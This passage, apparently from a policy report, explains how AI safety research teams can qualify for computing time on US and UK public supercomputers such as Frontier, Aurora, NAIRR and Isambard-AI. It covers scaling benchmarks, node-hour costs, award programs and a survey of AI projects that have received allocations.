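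A specific need is more promising, since the team only has to show that other available machines can't meet it. Suppose a team wants to retrain every parameter of a five-trillion-parameter model to test whether a harmful behavior comes back. At 16 bytes per parameter, this takes at least 80 TB of GPU memory, or 157 Frontier nodes. That is less than 2% of Frontier, but few universities could provide that much memory on one fast network.

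### Strong and weak scaling

Scaling tests measure how well a program uses additional nodes. In a strong-scaling test, the total work stays the same as the team adds nodes, so the run should finish sooner. In a weak-scaling test, the work per node stays the same, so the total work grows with the number of nodes and the run should take the same time.

If the smallest test takes T₀ hours on N₀ nodes and a larger one takes T hours on N nodes, then:

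strong-scaling efficiency = (N₀ × T₀) ÷ (N × T)

weak-scaling efficiency = T₀ ÷ T

The table gives invented results for an evaluation team running a trillion-parameter model on Frontier. Each copy of the model uses eight nodes and answers 4,000 prompts an hour. Loading the model takes 6 minutes in the two smaller tests, 9 minutes on 512 nodes and 18 minutes on 2,048. Loading is slower in the larger tests because more copies read from the same file system at once.

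| Nodes | Copies of the model | Strong: hours for 512,000 prompts in total | Strong efficiency | Weak: hours for 8,000 prompts per copy | Weak efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 1 | 128.1 | 100% | 2.10 | 100% |
| 64 | 8 | 16.1 | 99% | 2.10 | 100% |
| 512 | 64 | 2.15 | 93% | 2.15 | 98% |
| 2,048 | 256 | 0.80 | 63% | 2.30 | 91% |

On 2,048 nodes, loading the model takes 18 of the strong-scaling run's 48 minutes, so a team with only 512,000 prompts should use 512 nodes. If the team has two million prompts, the weak-scaling result applies, and the 2,048-node job is reasonably efficient.

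Efficiency alone can be misleading. If the same model answered prompts ten times more slowly, its strong-scaling efficiency on 2,048 nodes would be 94% instead of 63%, because loading would be a smaller share of the run. This is a good reason to follow Berrill and colleagues' advice and report the speed of the smallest test as well as the efficiency.

Good scaling also doesn't prove that a project needs Frontier. The copies in this example never exchange data, so they could run on several smaller machines and produce the same answers. Training one model across 500 nodes depends much more on the network, because the nodes have to combine their results after every step.

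### What AI projects can show instead

INCITE (2025) told applicants for 2026 awards that strong- or weak-scaling data "must be provided". In the 2027 instructions, INCITE uses "should" instead and also lets AI projects submit other measurements, such as GPU utilization, network traffic, and processor and memory power draw. In its readiness guidance, INCITE asks for data on whichever resource matters most to the project, whether computing, memory, network or disk.

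For an evaluation, the most useful measurements are probably prompts per second, GPU use and model loading time. For activation collection, the team should include the time spent writing results to disk, which could easily be the slowest step. In either case, the team should benchmark with the model, prompt lengths and software it plans to use in production, because INCITE doesn't want benchmarks from related software.

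Training needs an additional test. Teams that add nodes to a training run often have the model process more text before each parameter update. The run then processes more text per second, but the model may learn less from each piece. If going from 250 to 500 nodes doubles the speed but the model needs 30% more text to reach the same quality, training takes 65% of the original time, not half. INCITE asks AI projects that scale this way to justify the scientific value of the larger run and to discuss any difficulties with the training settings.

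Oak Ridge's AI benchmark, FORGE, which the laboratory used in choosing a successor to Frontier, is a good example to follow. According to Abraham and colleagues, FORGE measures the speed, scaling and energy efficiency of training a language model. It also tracks the model's prediction error and the total time to a solution, so a run that is fast but trains the model poorly would be easy to spot.

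INCITE also says it will consider the "limited history but dramatic growth" of AI work at this scale when judging readiness. This might help a team with fewer benchmarks than an established physics group, but INCITE still expects the code to run well. It encourages AI teams to contact the facilities before applying, which is sensible for any project with an unusual workload.

### When many small runs can qualify

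Most safety projects involve many separate runs, so INCITE's policy on ensembles matters more to them than the rule for single large jobs. Ensembles qualify only if the team has workflow software and the runs would take too long on a smaller machine. INCITE defines a smaller machine as any non-leadership system available through another allocation program, including university and national systems.

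The wait has to be an "untenable pacing issue", but INCITE doesn't specify how many days that means. A team can make its case by calculating how long the same work would take elsewhere. The table assumes the team could get 64 nodes as fast as Frontier's for the whole period, a generous assumption for many university groups.

| Work | Node-hours | Time on 64 nodes | Time on 20% of Frontier |
|---|---|---|---|
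| Collect activations for a billion tokens from a trillion-parameter model | 1,400 | 22 hours | 42 minutes |
| Run the evaluation team's full set of tests | 153,600 | 100 days | 3 days |
| Train 50 small models | 600,000 | 13 months | 13 days |

The estimate in the first row uses the earlier speed assumptions and is high, because many models of this size use only some of their parameters for each token. Activation collection clearly doesn't qualify. Expanding it wouldn't help much, because storage becomes a problem before computing does. Fifty billion tokens would take only about 70,000 node-hours, but saving every layer would fill 49 petabytes, or 7% of Frontier's main file system.

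The evaluation is a borderline case. The team could argue that 100 days is too long, since developers may replace an open-weight model after about four months. But a team that waits more than seven months for an INCITE award can't easily claim to need the answer in three days. Its argument would be stronger if it had to repeat the whole evaluation many times, for example on every saved copy of a model from a long training run.

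Training 50 models has the best chance of passing the technical assessment. Few teams could reserve 64 such nodes for thirteen months, which is also a long time to wait for one set of results. Four simultaneous training runs at 500 nodes each would use just over 20% of Frontier.

The workflow software has to start each run, record which runs have finished, restart those that fail and collect the results. This matters more in a long campaign. Frontier averaged 665 hours between outages of the whole system in 2024, according to Abraham and colleagues, so a 90-day campaign would have about three on average. Single nodes can also fail between outages. A training run should save its progress regularly, and an evaluation should save each batch of answers, so that one failure doesn't lose a day's work.

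Berrill and colleagues' example of "possibly yes" is an ensemble that runs under one large job or workflow manager and can read and write fast enough on the shared file system. Their example of "probably no" is millions of one-processor jobs that each need a local disk. A team that launches each evaluation with its own script would be closer to the second example until it combined the evaluations.

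### Why the facilities favor big jobs

A project that never needs Frontier's fast network could run on a cheaper machine. Oak Ridge also aims for capability jobs to account for at least 30% of the node-hours used in a new machine's first full year, and at least 35% in later years. A capability job must be a single job, so four separate 500-node jobs running at the same time don't count.

Frontier has exceeded its targets easily. The table shows the share of node-hours from capability jobs, as reported by Abraham and colleagues.

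| | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Target | 30% | 35% |
| All projects | 79.08% | 57.55% |
| INCITE projects | 77.87% | 56.18% |
| ALCC projects | 90.50% | 53.57% |

The 2024 figures should reassure a safety team that can't run every experiment at full scale. About 44% of INCITE's node-hours on Frontier that year, or roughly 19 million, came from jobs below the 20% threshold. Some of those jobs probably belonged to projects that also ran larger ones, so the figure doesn't show that a project with only small jobs would win time. Oak Ridge had little need to reject smaller jobs to meet its target, but it might become stricter if the share of node-hours from larger jobs kept falling.

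Oak Ridge "aggressively prioritizes" capability jobs in its scheduling system, so a 64-node job may wait longer than a 2,000-node job. Short jobs can sometimes run on idle nodes while the system gathers enough nodes for a large one.

This preference is awkward for exploratory research, because a large ensemble works best when the team can choose all its runs in advance. For example, the interpretability plan includes 200 suppression tests, each on 16 nodes for five hours. If the tests are independent, the team can run them all at once on 3,200 nodes in five hours. If each result determines which feature to test next, the team must run them one at a time, which takes 1,000 hours, or about six weeks.

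Running the tests in groups is a reasonable compromise. The team could run 124 at once, using 20% of Frontier, then study the results for a week before choosing the other 76. This would waste some node-hours on tests that a slower approach would have skipped, so the team should do it only if the time saved is worth more than those hours, and not just to make its jobs look bigger.

### Whether ALCC requires proof of scaling

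The Department of Energy gives conflicting guidance on scaling data. Its FAQ says that applicants don't have to demonstrate scalability but should include any data they have. Its proposal template says that strong- or weak-scaling data "must be provided".

It isn't clear whether the FAQ or the template is right. The FAQ answer looks old, because it describes the pre-proposal as new and ALCC has since dropped that step. But the template's wording is almost identical to INCITE's 2026 version, so DOE may have copied the requirement without meaning to make it strict. A team that can get scaling data should include it, and a team that can't should ask the program before giving up.

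Computational experts at the facilities check ALCC proposals, and the computational plan is one of the program's three review criteria. Applicants must describe their software in detail, and AI teams must say whether it is already installed and working on the machine. ALCC may reject a proposal for Frontier or Aurora without review if the project won't use the GPUs.

ALCC is probably easier for a team whose jobs are moderately large. A project that trains each model on 500 nodes could report its performance at that size without arguing that the whole set of runs counts as capability computing. It would still have to show that its work matters to a DOE program, which may be harder than producing a scaling chart.

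### What the proof costs

A one-hour test on 20% of Frontier uses about 1,970 node-hours, or 1,900 by the older node count. That is roughly a tenth of a typical discretionary award at Oak Ridge. The same test on Aurora uses about 2,125 node-hours.

A typical award would still cover a full set of tests, including porting and failed runs. Running the code for half an hour on each of 64, 256, 1,024 and 1,972 nodes uses 1,658 node-hours. Running each test three times, to see how much the results vary, brings the total to about 5,000. Porting and failed tests might add a few thousand more. Berrill and colleagues describe awards for this kind of preparation as "up to thousands of node-hours", so a team should list its planned tests in the application.

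Training a whole model as a benchmark would be wasteful. Each of the 50 models takes 12,000 node-hours to train, but one-hour tests on 125, 250 and 500 nodes take 875 in total. Training four models at once for another hour would take 2,000 node-hours and show whether they slow each other down when they save their progress. The team could use a smaller model to check how well training works with different settings.

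If a job on 1,972 nodes crashes after 40 minutes, the team loses about 1,300 node-hours, so it should first run the complete workflow on a few nodes, including loading the model and saving the results. It should move to larger tests only once that works.

A team that can't run a test at full scale can still apply, but Berrill and colleagues say it then needs "a very tight story" about how it will succeed. In the evaluation example, a team with results for up to 512 nodes could measure how loading time grows with the number of copies, estimate the loading time for 2,048 nodes, and explain how it will reduce the delay. An estimate is weaker evidence than a test because some problems may appear only at the larger size.

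insideHPC's *ALCF Issues AI for Science Program Call for Proposals, Feb. 27 Deadline* (2026) describes an Argonne program that may be another option for teams planning to use Aurora. It gives AI projects computing time and a staff collaborator to prepare them for INCITE or ALCC. The program is for large-scale scientific applications of AI, so a safety team would need to explain how its work fits.

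### Common reasons for a poor rating

Judging by INCITE's form and advice, these are the most likely reasons for a safety project to get a poor rating:

| Problem | How it appears in a proposal |
|---|---|
| A smaller machine would do | Every run fits on 64 nodes or fewer, and the team hasn't estimated how long the work would take elsewhere |
| The benchmark doesn't match the project | The chart covers an 8-billion-parameter model on one node, but the team plans to run a trillion-parameter model on 2,048 |
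| The code scales well but is slow | The team gives efficiencies without the number of prompts per second or the time per training step |
| The timing leaves out slow steps | The tests include generating text but not loading the model or saving activations |
| The software isn't ready | An essential package works only on NVIDIA GPUs, and the plan has no date for porting it |
| Nobody is responsible for performance | The team still has to hire its engineer |
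| The runs have no manager | The plan lists 10,000 separate jobs and no software to track or restart them |
| The request doesn't follow from the tests | The benchmark implies 8,000 node-hours per model, but the budget has 12,000 without an explanation |

A team can fix most of these problems, but not the first, with a few months of preparation and a discretionary award. If a project's runs are small and can wait, better benchmarks will only make it clearer that the project doesn't need INCITE.

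## Relying on discretionary and other small awards

A safety project that doesn't need INCITE can apply for discretionary time on the same machines. These awards suit exploratory research in some ways, because a team can apply at any time and doesn't have to plan a year of experiments in 15 pages. But both centers use the awards largely to prepare teams for INCITE and ALCC, so they are harder to depend on for several years.

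### What Oak Ridge's awards are for

Abraham and colleagues list three goals for Oak Ridge's discretionary time: preparing users for INCITE and ALCC, supporting partnerships that advance DOE's and the laboratory's own plans, and bringing in new and nontraditional research topics. The third goal suits AI safety best, but the Oak Ridge Leadership Computing Facility doesn't mention it in its guidance for new users, which says the awards are for preparation, scaling tests and improving software performance.

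The broader description is probably closer to practice, because OLCF's *Director’s Discretionary (DD) Allocation Review Form* (2024) explicitly includes exploratory pilots in one of its four categories:

| Category | Length | Purpose | A safety project that might fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leadership computing preparation | 6–12 months | Exploratory pilots and possible future INCITE or ALCC projects | A first test of whether suppressing a feature changes a model's behavior |
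| Application software development | Up to 12 months | Developing, porting and benchmarking code | Porting autoencoder software from NVIDIA to AMD GPUs |
| Scaling studies | 1–6 months | Benchmarks for an INCITE or ALCC proposal the team is already writing | Timing training runs on 125, 250 and 500 nodes |
| Strategic partnerships | 6–12 months | Work that fits DOE's and Oak Ridge's priorities | A joint study of errors in AI models that Oak Ridge's scientists use |

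Most exploratory safety projects belong in the first category. A partnership is possible, but the team would need someone at Oak Ridge who wants the results. Abraham and colleagues' examples include projects supported by the laboratory's internal research fund and work with the University of Tennessee.

### How Oak Ridge chooses projects

The application is much shorter than INCITE's. OLCF asks for a "brief abstract" covering the project's objectives, milestones and significance, then for details of the software, the largest runs so far and the storage needed. Some questions are written for physics simulations. One asks applicants to describe the mathematics behind their code and suggests differential equations as examples. A safety team can describe its model and training method instead.

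Independent referees review each request, and Oak Ridge's Resource Utilization Council makes the decision. The referees score scientific merit from 1 to 5, and the size and length of the request on the same scale. They also judge the team's staffing and technical readiness, and can suggest a different number of node-hours. Applicants receive anonymous feedback, but referees can also send the council comments that applicants don't see.

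OLCF tells referees to score merit only if they are qualified to. If none of them knows AI safety, a proposal could reach the council without a merit score, and its technical readiness would presumably matter more. Applicants would do well to explain in the abstract, in terms a physicist would follow, what the experiment could show and why that matters.

OLCF also tells referees that it limits the number of projects it accepts so that its staff can work closely with each one. There doesn't seem to be a published acceptance rate, so it is hard to say how selective the program is.

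### The question about 20% of Frontier

If a project is a scientific campaign, referees look for evidence that it scales beyond 20% of Frontier (1,972 nodes), uses the GPUs effectively and has software to automate its jobs. This is odd, because the program is meant partly to help teams collect such evidence. A first-time applicant has no access to Frontier and can't have tested anything on that many of its nodes.

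The requirement is less strict than it sounds because OLCF accepts "many-task scaling" as well as a single large job. Running 247 copies of a model on eight nodes each should therefore meet it. Referees also rate readiness on a scale from "Ready" to "Not Ready", with no stated minimum.

Applying as a pilot doesn't clearly avoid the question, because referees must also classify each project as a scientific campaign or software development, and a pilot that tries to answer a research question looks like a small campaign. The team should say that it hasn't run at this scale, show results from whatever machine it has used, and explain how it expects the work to grow. Since the program officially includes pilots, referees would probably accept this for a modest request, but OLCF doesn't guarantee it.

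Software development is a safer category for a team whose code needs work. Referees then assess the development plan, including whether Frontier has the necessary compilers and libraries and whether the team is aiming for both scale and GPU acceleration. An interpretability team could propose to spend six months porting its autoencoder software to AMD GPUs and testing it by training autoencoders on a real model. Those tests might well produce a publishable finding. But a team with working code shouldn't call a research campaign software development, because the lead researcher promises to keep the work within the scope that Oak Ridge approved.

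### Renewals, priority and pauses

Oak Ridge's awards typically last a year or less. A project can request a three-month extension or a renewal of up to 12 more months, according to Abraham and colleagues, so a team can hope for about two years on one project. An average award of 28,800 node-hours plus a renewal of the same size would total 57,600 node-hours.

INCITE and ALCC cut slow projects' allocations on set dates, but this is a much smaller concern for discretionary awards. Oak Ridge still monitors how quickly projects in all three programs use their hours, so a discretionary team should warn the center before a long pause. Reporting is light, since only industrial projects have to submit quarterly reports and the rest submit one report at the end.

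Discretionary jobs have medium priority in the queue, while INCITE and ALCC jobs have high priority. The wait may be worse late in the year. Starting in October 2024, Oak Ridge let INCITE projects use up to 125% of their awards without the usual penalties, because it wanted the program to receive all its promised hours. A discretionary team with a December deadline would compete with those projects, so it should try to finish its larger runs by September.

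### Argonne's shorter awards

Argonne's discretionary awards usually last three to six months and are renewable. ALCF describes them as "start up" awards for researchers working toward INCITE or ALCC. Every project must demonstrate a need for leadership-class machines. ALCF also advises anyone who has never had an award to start with this program, so a lack of experience shouldn't count against a safety team.

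*Aurora Experiences and ALCF Update* (Martin, 2025) describes the awards' purpose slightly more broadly, as "rapid allocations for project prep and immediate needs". A safety team might have an immediate need if a developer released a new open-weight model and the team wanted to study it before many people were using it. The team would still have to explain why it needed Aurora.

A three-month award leaves little time for research. If approval takes the two to three months estimated earlier, a team would have to request more time almost as soon as it started computing. A renewal may be faster because the user agreements are already in place. Argonne also lets the lead researcher of an active project ask for additional hours, which would help a team that needs to run a slightly larger experiment after its first result.

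Argonne's choice of hardware is the strongest reason for a safety team to consider it. Discretionary projects can use Polaris and a smaller machine, Sophia, which both have NVIDIA GPUs. Sophia's 24 nodes have eight A100s each, and ALCF runs a service on it that answers prompts using open-weight models, according to ALCF's *APEX Proposal Requirements and Submissions Instructions*. An evaluation team could use that service without loading a model itself. Polaris has 560 nodes with 160 GB of GPU memory each, so a 70-billion-parameter model would barely fit on one node and would run more easily on two.

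ALCF doesn't explain how the need for leadership-class machines applies to a project that asks only for Sophia. A plan to develop the experiment on Sophia and then move to Aurora would be easier to defend than a plan to use only Sophia.

### How many teams the program could support

Discretionary users consumed about 6.77 million node-hours on Frontier in 2024. That equals about 235 awards at the average size of 28,800 node-hours, though the actual number of projects was probably different because award sizes varied widely and some projects ran across two calendar years. The same amount would have covered only about eight average-sized INCITE awards.

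Aurora's discretionary share should be around 4.9 million node-hours a year, based on the 29.3 million that INCITE awarded from its 60% share. On Polaris, discretionary projects received 966,200 node-hours in 2024, equivalent to roughly 480,000 on Aurora by INCITE's conversion.

An average award on Frontier would keep a trillion-parameter model loaded on eight nodes for 150 days, well over the 90 days that the interpretability team in the earlier example needed. The same award would train eight 8-billion-parameter models on 100 billion tokens each. But it would cover only two of the 50 larger training runs, and less than half of the branching evaluation if the team went on to retrain 20 models.

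If safety projects won 5% of Frontier's discretionary time, about 12 teams a year could each receive an average-sized award. That would be useful to a small field, but one project needing 300,000 node-hours would take the place of about ten average-sized ones.

### Moving up to a larger program

INCITE describes its awards as often 100 times greater than those of more widely available programs. On Frontier, the average INCITE award for 2026 was about 29 times the average discretionary award in 2024. The average ALCC award across all machines was about 24 times that discretionary average.

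A good first award would give a team the preliminary result, scaling chart and measurement of the compute each run uses that it needs to make this jump. A 12-month discretionary award that starts in September covers both ALCC's January deadline and the wait until computing begins in July. The same award would end in August, after INCITE's June deadline but before its February start. A three-month extension would last only to the end of November, so the team would need a renewal to avoid a gap.

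Some teams will never want a larger award, because they run small experiments and don't expect them to grow. Neither center seems to require discretionary projects to eventually apply to INCITE or ALCC, so a team can use one award, publish its results and leave.

The team would have difficulty when it wanted to continue. At Argonne, it would have to keep showing that it needs a leadership-class machine, in a program meant for groups moving toward larger awards. At Oak Ridge, it could say that it is bringing in a new research topic, but this would become less convincing each year. By the third year, referees could reasonably question whether the work was still a pilot.

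A team whose question changes every year or two could honestly apply for a new pilot each time. This suits exploratory research quite well, because the team isn't committed to experiments that no longer make sense. But the team couldn't promise a new postdoc three years of computing, and would have to keep writing applications. A group that wants to run the same modest evaluation on every new model would be better off with a university cluster or a cloud provider.

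### Other small awards in the United States

The table compares other awards that a US team might consider. It is based on the instructions for Argonne's AI program, ALCF's *AI Program for EXploration (APEX)* and *NAIRR Program*, and NERSC's 2026 AI call and general application form. The National Science Foundation (NSF) leads the National AI Research Resource (NAIRR).

| Award | Computing time | Length | Main difficulty for a safety team |
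|---|---|---|---|
| NERSC exploratory | Up to 250 node-hours | Renewed yearly | Very small |
| NERSC director's reserve | Varies | Renewed yearly | Open only through special calls or by prior arrangement |
| NERSC AI for Science, 2026 | Up to 10,000 GPU node-hours at first | Until January 19, 2027 | Has to produce new science outcomes |
| Argonne APEX, 2026 | Up to 250,000 node-hours a year on Aurora and 25,000 on Polaris | 2 years, with a review after 1 | Has to apply AI to a scientific field |
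| NAIRR Pilot | Depends on the machine | 12 months | Open only to US institutions |

NERSC's exploratory award would cover about ten days on one node. That is enough to check whether some software works, but an older NERSC description limits the award to nodes without GPUs, so an AI team should ask about GPU access before applying. The applicant must also name the DOE science program that funds the research or will oversee it later.

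The AI for Science award is more useful. Each GPU node has four A100s, so 10,000 node-hours provide 40,000 GPU-hours, or about 5,000 node-hours on Aurora by INCITE's conversion. NERSC reviewed proposals as they arrived and offered more time to projects that could use it well. But it wanted proof-of-concept results and a well-defined scope, and scored proposals partly on their relevance to DOE's science mission. A team that had already found a mechanism in one model could propose to look for it in others, but a team still choosing its method would have trouble meeting these requirements.

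Most NERSC projects apply through a separate yearly competition for work that supports DOE's science mission. The center accepts requests all year in principle, but it distributes most of its time before the year begins, and it stopped accepting new projects for 2025 in November of that year. Applicants can say what percentage of their hours they expect to use each quarter, and NERSC uses those percentages when it decides whether to take hours back. This would help an exploratory team, which could put 10% for a quarter when it expects to be studying results.

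APEX is the most interesting of these programs for projects between the discretionary program and INCITE in size. Proposals have a strict five-page limit, and Argonne asks applicants to explain the "experimental or exploratory nature" of their approach. In 2026, projects started nine weeks after the deadline. Argonne also provides some teams with a postdoc and pays the postdoc's salary.

However, ALCF scores APEX proposals on their contribution to DOE's mission, and it requires current or future funding and meaningful access to the team's data and software. A general study of deception probably wouldn't fit, but a team that included a chemist might be able to study whether an AI agent that steers chemistry experiments reports its failures honestly, if the work also improved the experiments. APEX had one deadline in February 2026, so a team should ask whether Argonne plans another call before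 designing a project around it.

### The National AI Research Resource

Of the US routes, NAIRR most explicitly supports safety research. NSF, DOE and private partners launched it as a pilot in January 2024 to give researchers access to computers, models and data. In its first call, described in NAIRR Pilot's *NAIRRPilot Call Instructions*, the program prioritized "Safe, Secure and Trustworthy AI", including interpretability, testing and resistance to attacks, but still considered other projects.

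That priority soon weakened. The call that opened in May 2024 listed AI safety, reliability, security and privacy together as one of 13 focus areas, alongside subjects such as cancer treatment and farming. Safety still had a higher priority there than it has in INCITE or ALCC.

The pilot's timetable also suited exploratory work. The program promised to decide by the end of the month on requests received by the 15th, so a team that thought of an experiment in early July could have had an answer by August. Nonprofits were clearly eligible, unlike at ALCC. Individual machines had their own eligibility rules, and some had more time left than others.

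The pilot was due to expire in January 2026, but NSF is now making NAIRR a permanent part of its research infrastructure (GovExec, 2026). In September, NSF awarded the San Diego Supercomputer Center $35 million over five years to run a national operations center for NAIRR (Bruch, 2026). The money is for coordinating the providers and operating the shared portal, so it doesn't by itself add many GPUs. Senators reintroduced a bill this year to establish NAIRR in law (MeriTalk), which would make the program harder for a future administration to drop.

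For a safety team with fairly small experiments, NAIRR looks like a better first application than a discretionary award, because the team doesn't have to claim that it is preparing for Frontier. The team should check the current call, though, since the pilot's monthly decisions and list of topics may change under the new center.

### How the UK does it

The UK's AI Research Resource is a group of public supercomputers built for AI. *The AI Research Resource and the UK's compute needs* (Salmon, 2026) reports that the first stage received £250 million and that the government has pledged more than £1 billion to expand the resource. It is open to researchers based in the UK, so an American team would need a UK-based partner to lead the project.

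The smallest award provides up to 10,000 GPU-hours over three months, enough to run four GPUs continuously. UKRI, the UK's national research funding agency, describes the process in *Isambard-AI and Zenith AIRR supercomputers*. It carries out a light review, assigns time every two weeks, and aims to give successful applicants access about a month after they apply. If it has too many good proposals, it chooses among them partly at random and favors teams that haven't used the machines before. A project that has used over 90% of its hours can request another 50%.

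The topics include algorithms that resist attacks and can explain their decisions, which is close to some safety research. The rules suit a team with a small, uncertain idea better than Oak Ridge's do, because applicants don't have to answer a question about using a fifth of the machine. But UKRI extends the three-month limit only in exceptional circumstances, so a team that paused for six weeks to think would lose about half its time.

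In the summer of 2026, larger projects could apply for between 50,000 and 1.4 million GPU-hours through the UK government's *AI open access call*. Applications closed on July 17, and the earliest projects could start on August 24, just over five weeks later. The wait is much longer at ALCC and INCITE.

The UK government saved time by having applicants review each other's proposals. *Distributed peer review applicant and reviewer guidance* required each applicant to review up to five proposals within three to four weeks, and anyone who missed the deadline could no longer receive an award. The arrangement could help or hurt a safety team, because its reviewers would all use AI but most would work on subjects such as fusion or medicine. Safety was not one of the six priority areas, although one of them covered new algorithms and software.

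An earlier UK call had another feature that would suit exploratory projects. If a team was new to the machines, UKRI treated the first month as a test and released the full award only after the team had shown that its approach worked and could grow. INCITE and ALCC could do something similar for a project with branches, by committing the first stage's hours and holding back the rest until the team reached its first decision. The drawback is that the program would have to reserve hours the project might not need.

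### Proposals to reserve public computing for safety

While the US government was still designing NAIRR, several researchers suggested that it should favor safety work. Dakota Cary of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology argued that NAIRR should support research on the safety, security, privacy and equity of AI systems (Cary, in *Recommendations for the National AI Research Resource Task Force*). He wanted the program to concentrate on developers and researchers whom the market serves badly. He asked for priority but didn't propose a fixed share of the computing time.

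The UK has gone further, but mainly for government researchers. The UK government's *UK Compute Roadmap* (2025) promises dedicated computing to the AI Security Institute, the government body that tests advanced models. The institute decides how to use this capacity, so its researchers can follow up an unexpected result without waiting for a yearly competition. Outside researchers don't automatically get any of it.

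Researchers can apply to the Alignment Project, a fund for research on making AI systems behave as people intend. The UK government announced grants of up to £1 million, along with up to £5 million in cloud computing credits from Amazon. The AI Security Institute says grants in 2025 ranged from £50,000 to £1 million. Unlike a DOE allocation, the fund can pay for researchers as well as machines, and cloud credits are easier to use irregularly than an allocation.

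GovAI, an AI governance research organization, made a different suggestion for NAIRR in its *Submission to the Request for Information (RFI) on Implementing Initial Findings*. It recommended letting researchers spend their computing budgets on existing models through an API, an online connection to a model that runs on its developer's computers. In a related post, *Compute Funds and Pre-trained Models*, GovAI noted that the computing needed to train leading models had been doubling about every six months. A public fund would struggle to keep up with that growth, whatever share it gave to safety.

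This argument points to a real weakness, because many evaluations need access to the newest commercial models, which node-hours on Frontier can't provide. The argument is much weaker for interpretability, because an ordinary API returns a model's answers but not its activations. A team that wants to suppress a feature therefore has to run the model itself or persuade the developer to give it deeper access. Nor is it a direct reply to the idea of a reserved share, which seems to have received little published criticism.

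INCITE's Early Career Track is a precedent for a small reserve at DOE. If Oak Ridge had reserved 10% of its discretionary time for safety in 2024, it would have provided about 677,000 node-hours, enough for 23 awards of average size. That is about 1% of the time the three programs used on Frontier that year. Safety proposals would compete with each other, which would help when referees can't judge how they compare with a fusion simulation.

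The best objection to a reserve is that "safety" is hard to define. A team that wants to make a model more reliable at writing code could describe its experiments as either safety research or product development, and a reserve would give it a reason to choose safety. Oak Ridge would need referees who could tell the difference. A year with too few good proposals would be an easier problem, because Oak Ridge could return the unused hours to the general pool. Competition within the reserve would keep it close to the merit review that the 2004 law requires.

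## AI projects that have received leadership computing time

The rules of INCITE and ALCC leave some room for AI safety research, but their latest lists of awards include many AI projects and almost none about safety. These lists are the best public evidence of what the programs choose, and they give each project's lead researcher, machines, node-hours and usually a short summary.

### Counting the awards

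The table sorts the projects by what their summaries describe. The INCITE column covers 2026 and comes from INCITE's published project summaries. The ALCC column covers the year starting in July 2025 and comes from similar summaries in the DOE Office of Science's *2025 ASCR Leadership Computing Challenge Award*.

| Type of project | Sorting rule | INCITE | ALCC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety | Mainly studies the risks, inner workings, robustness or misuse of AI models | 0 | 2 |
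| AI model | Its main product is an AI model | 10 | 9 |
| AI as a tool | Uses AI or machine learning, but its main result belongs to another science | 16 | 7 |
| No AI | Doesn't mention AI, or only expects others to train AI on its data | 49 | 29 |
| Total | | 75 | 47 |

The ALCC column covers the first 47 of the 56 projects in alphabetical order of lead researcher, so the full counts could be higher. INCITE announced 75 awards, but the index of its collection lists 78 names. The table covers the 75 names with a text summary. One of the other three is William Collins, whose project INCITE (2025) describes as using machine learning to simulate weather extremes, which would count as "AI as a tool".

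The counts leave out discretionary awards, a significant gap because that program is the most likely to support exploratory work. Abraham and colleagues list Oak Ridge's 2024 discretionary projects in an appendix, with separate tables for the protected and ordinary parts of Frontier. A safety team could look for similar projects in those tables and ask their leaders how they applied.

By this count, 35% of the INCITE projects and 38% of the ALCC projects involve some AI. The ten INCITE projects that mainly build AI models received 3.2 million node-hours on Frontier, about 9% of what INCITE awarded there, and 6.35 million on Aurora, about 22%.

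But nine of those ten models serve a particular science, such as medicine, genetics or fusion. The exception is AuroraGPT, a family of general language models for scientists. AuroraGPT and a JPMorgan Chase-led study of a quantum computing algorithm are the only two of the list's 75 projects that INCITE files under computer science, the category that suits safety research best. That small number is discouraging, although the list doesn't show how many computer scientists applied.

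ALCC's list looks somewhat better for research on AI itself. Of its nine AI-model projects, five are mainly about AI or software:

- a scientific assistant
- a general model for scientific data
- a way to train models without pooling private data
- language models for supercomputer code
- energy-efficient neural networks

The other four build models for fusion reactors, satellite traffic, materials and X-ray experiments.

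### Titles and summaries can mislead

In Daniel Jacobson's INCITE project at Oak Ridge, "Mechanistic Large Language Model for Biological Network Reasoning", the team plans to train Llama 4 Maverick, an open-weight Meta model with 400 billion parameters, on data about how molecules in cells interact. "Mechanistic" refers here to the mechanisms of genes and proteins, not to mechanistic interpretability, which tries to work out a model's internal steps.

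The project is still a useful technical precedent. INCITE gave it 750,000 node-hours on Frontier, so the program's reviewers and assessors evidently accepted that a team could work with an open-weight model of that size on AMD GPUs. Meta released the model in April 2025, so it will be about 20 months old when the award ends, but its age matters little for a question about biology.

Two projects use "trustworthy" to mean kinds of reliability, and neither studies whether a model might deceive its users or help someone cause harm. Pei Zhang's INCITE project, also at Oak Ridge, is building a "trustworthy" model of turbulence with 650,000 node-hours on Frontier. Its summary is mainly about speed, scale and whether the model works on new problems. In Massimiliano Lupo Pasini's ALCC project on materials, trustworthiness means comparing several models to estimate how confident to be in a predicted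 structure.

The sorting can also miss safety work inside a larger project, because summaries are only a few paragraphs long and a team might spend a tenth of its hours testing how its model fails without mentioning it. The boundaries between the other groups are uncertain too. For example, Jun Fang's ALCC project at Argonne is developing an AI-powered application for designing nuclear reactors. The table lists it under "AI as a tool" because the application also runs ordinary fluid simulations, but someone else could reasonably call it an AI-model project.

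### The awards closest to safety

Five awards are the most useful precedents for a safety team. The table lists their node-hours, including time on Perlmutter, the main machine at NERSC.

| Lead researcher | Program | Node-hours | Part closest to safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emmanouil Koukoumidis, Oumi | ALCC | 100,000 on Polaris; 147,500 on Perlmutter's GPU nodes | Alignment and reliability |
| Heidi Hanson, Oak Ridge | ALCC | 200,000 on Frontier | Leaks of private data |
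| Harshitha Menon, Lawrence Livermore | ALCC | 300,000 on Frontier; 200,000 on Aurora; 200,000 on Perlmutter's GPU nodes | Tracing outputs to training data |
| Michael Mahoney, Lawrence Berkeley | ALCC | 376,000 on Frontier; 300,000 on Perlmutter's GPU nodes | Behavior on unfamiliar data |
| Silvia Crivelli, Lawrence Berkeley | INCITE | 700,000 on Frontier; 100,000 on Aurora | Explaining a medical model's behavior |

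Only the Oumi and Hanson projects count as safety in the earlier table, because the others mainly build models.

#### Oumi's alignment project

The Oumi project is called "Causal Online Alignment for Reliable Foundation Models". A foundation model is a large model that people can adapt to many tasks. The project's title is the closest on either list to what safety researchers usually study. The DOE Office of Science published no summary of the project, so its aim, its plan and DOE's reason for choosing it are unclear. It might study how models go wrong, or it might mainly try to make a commercial product more dependable.

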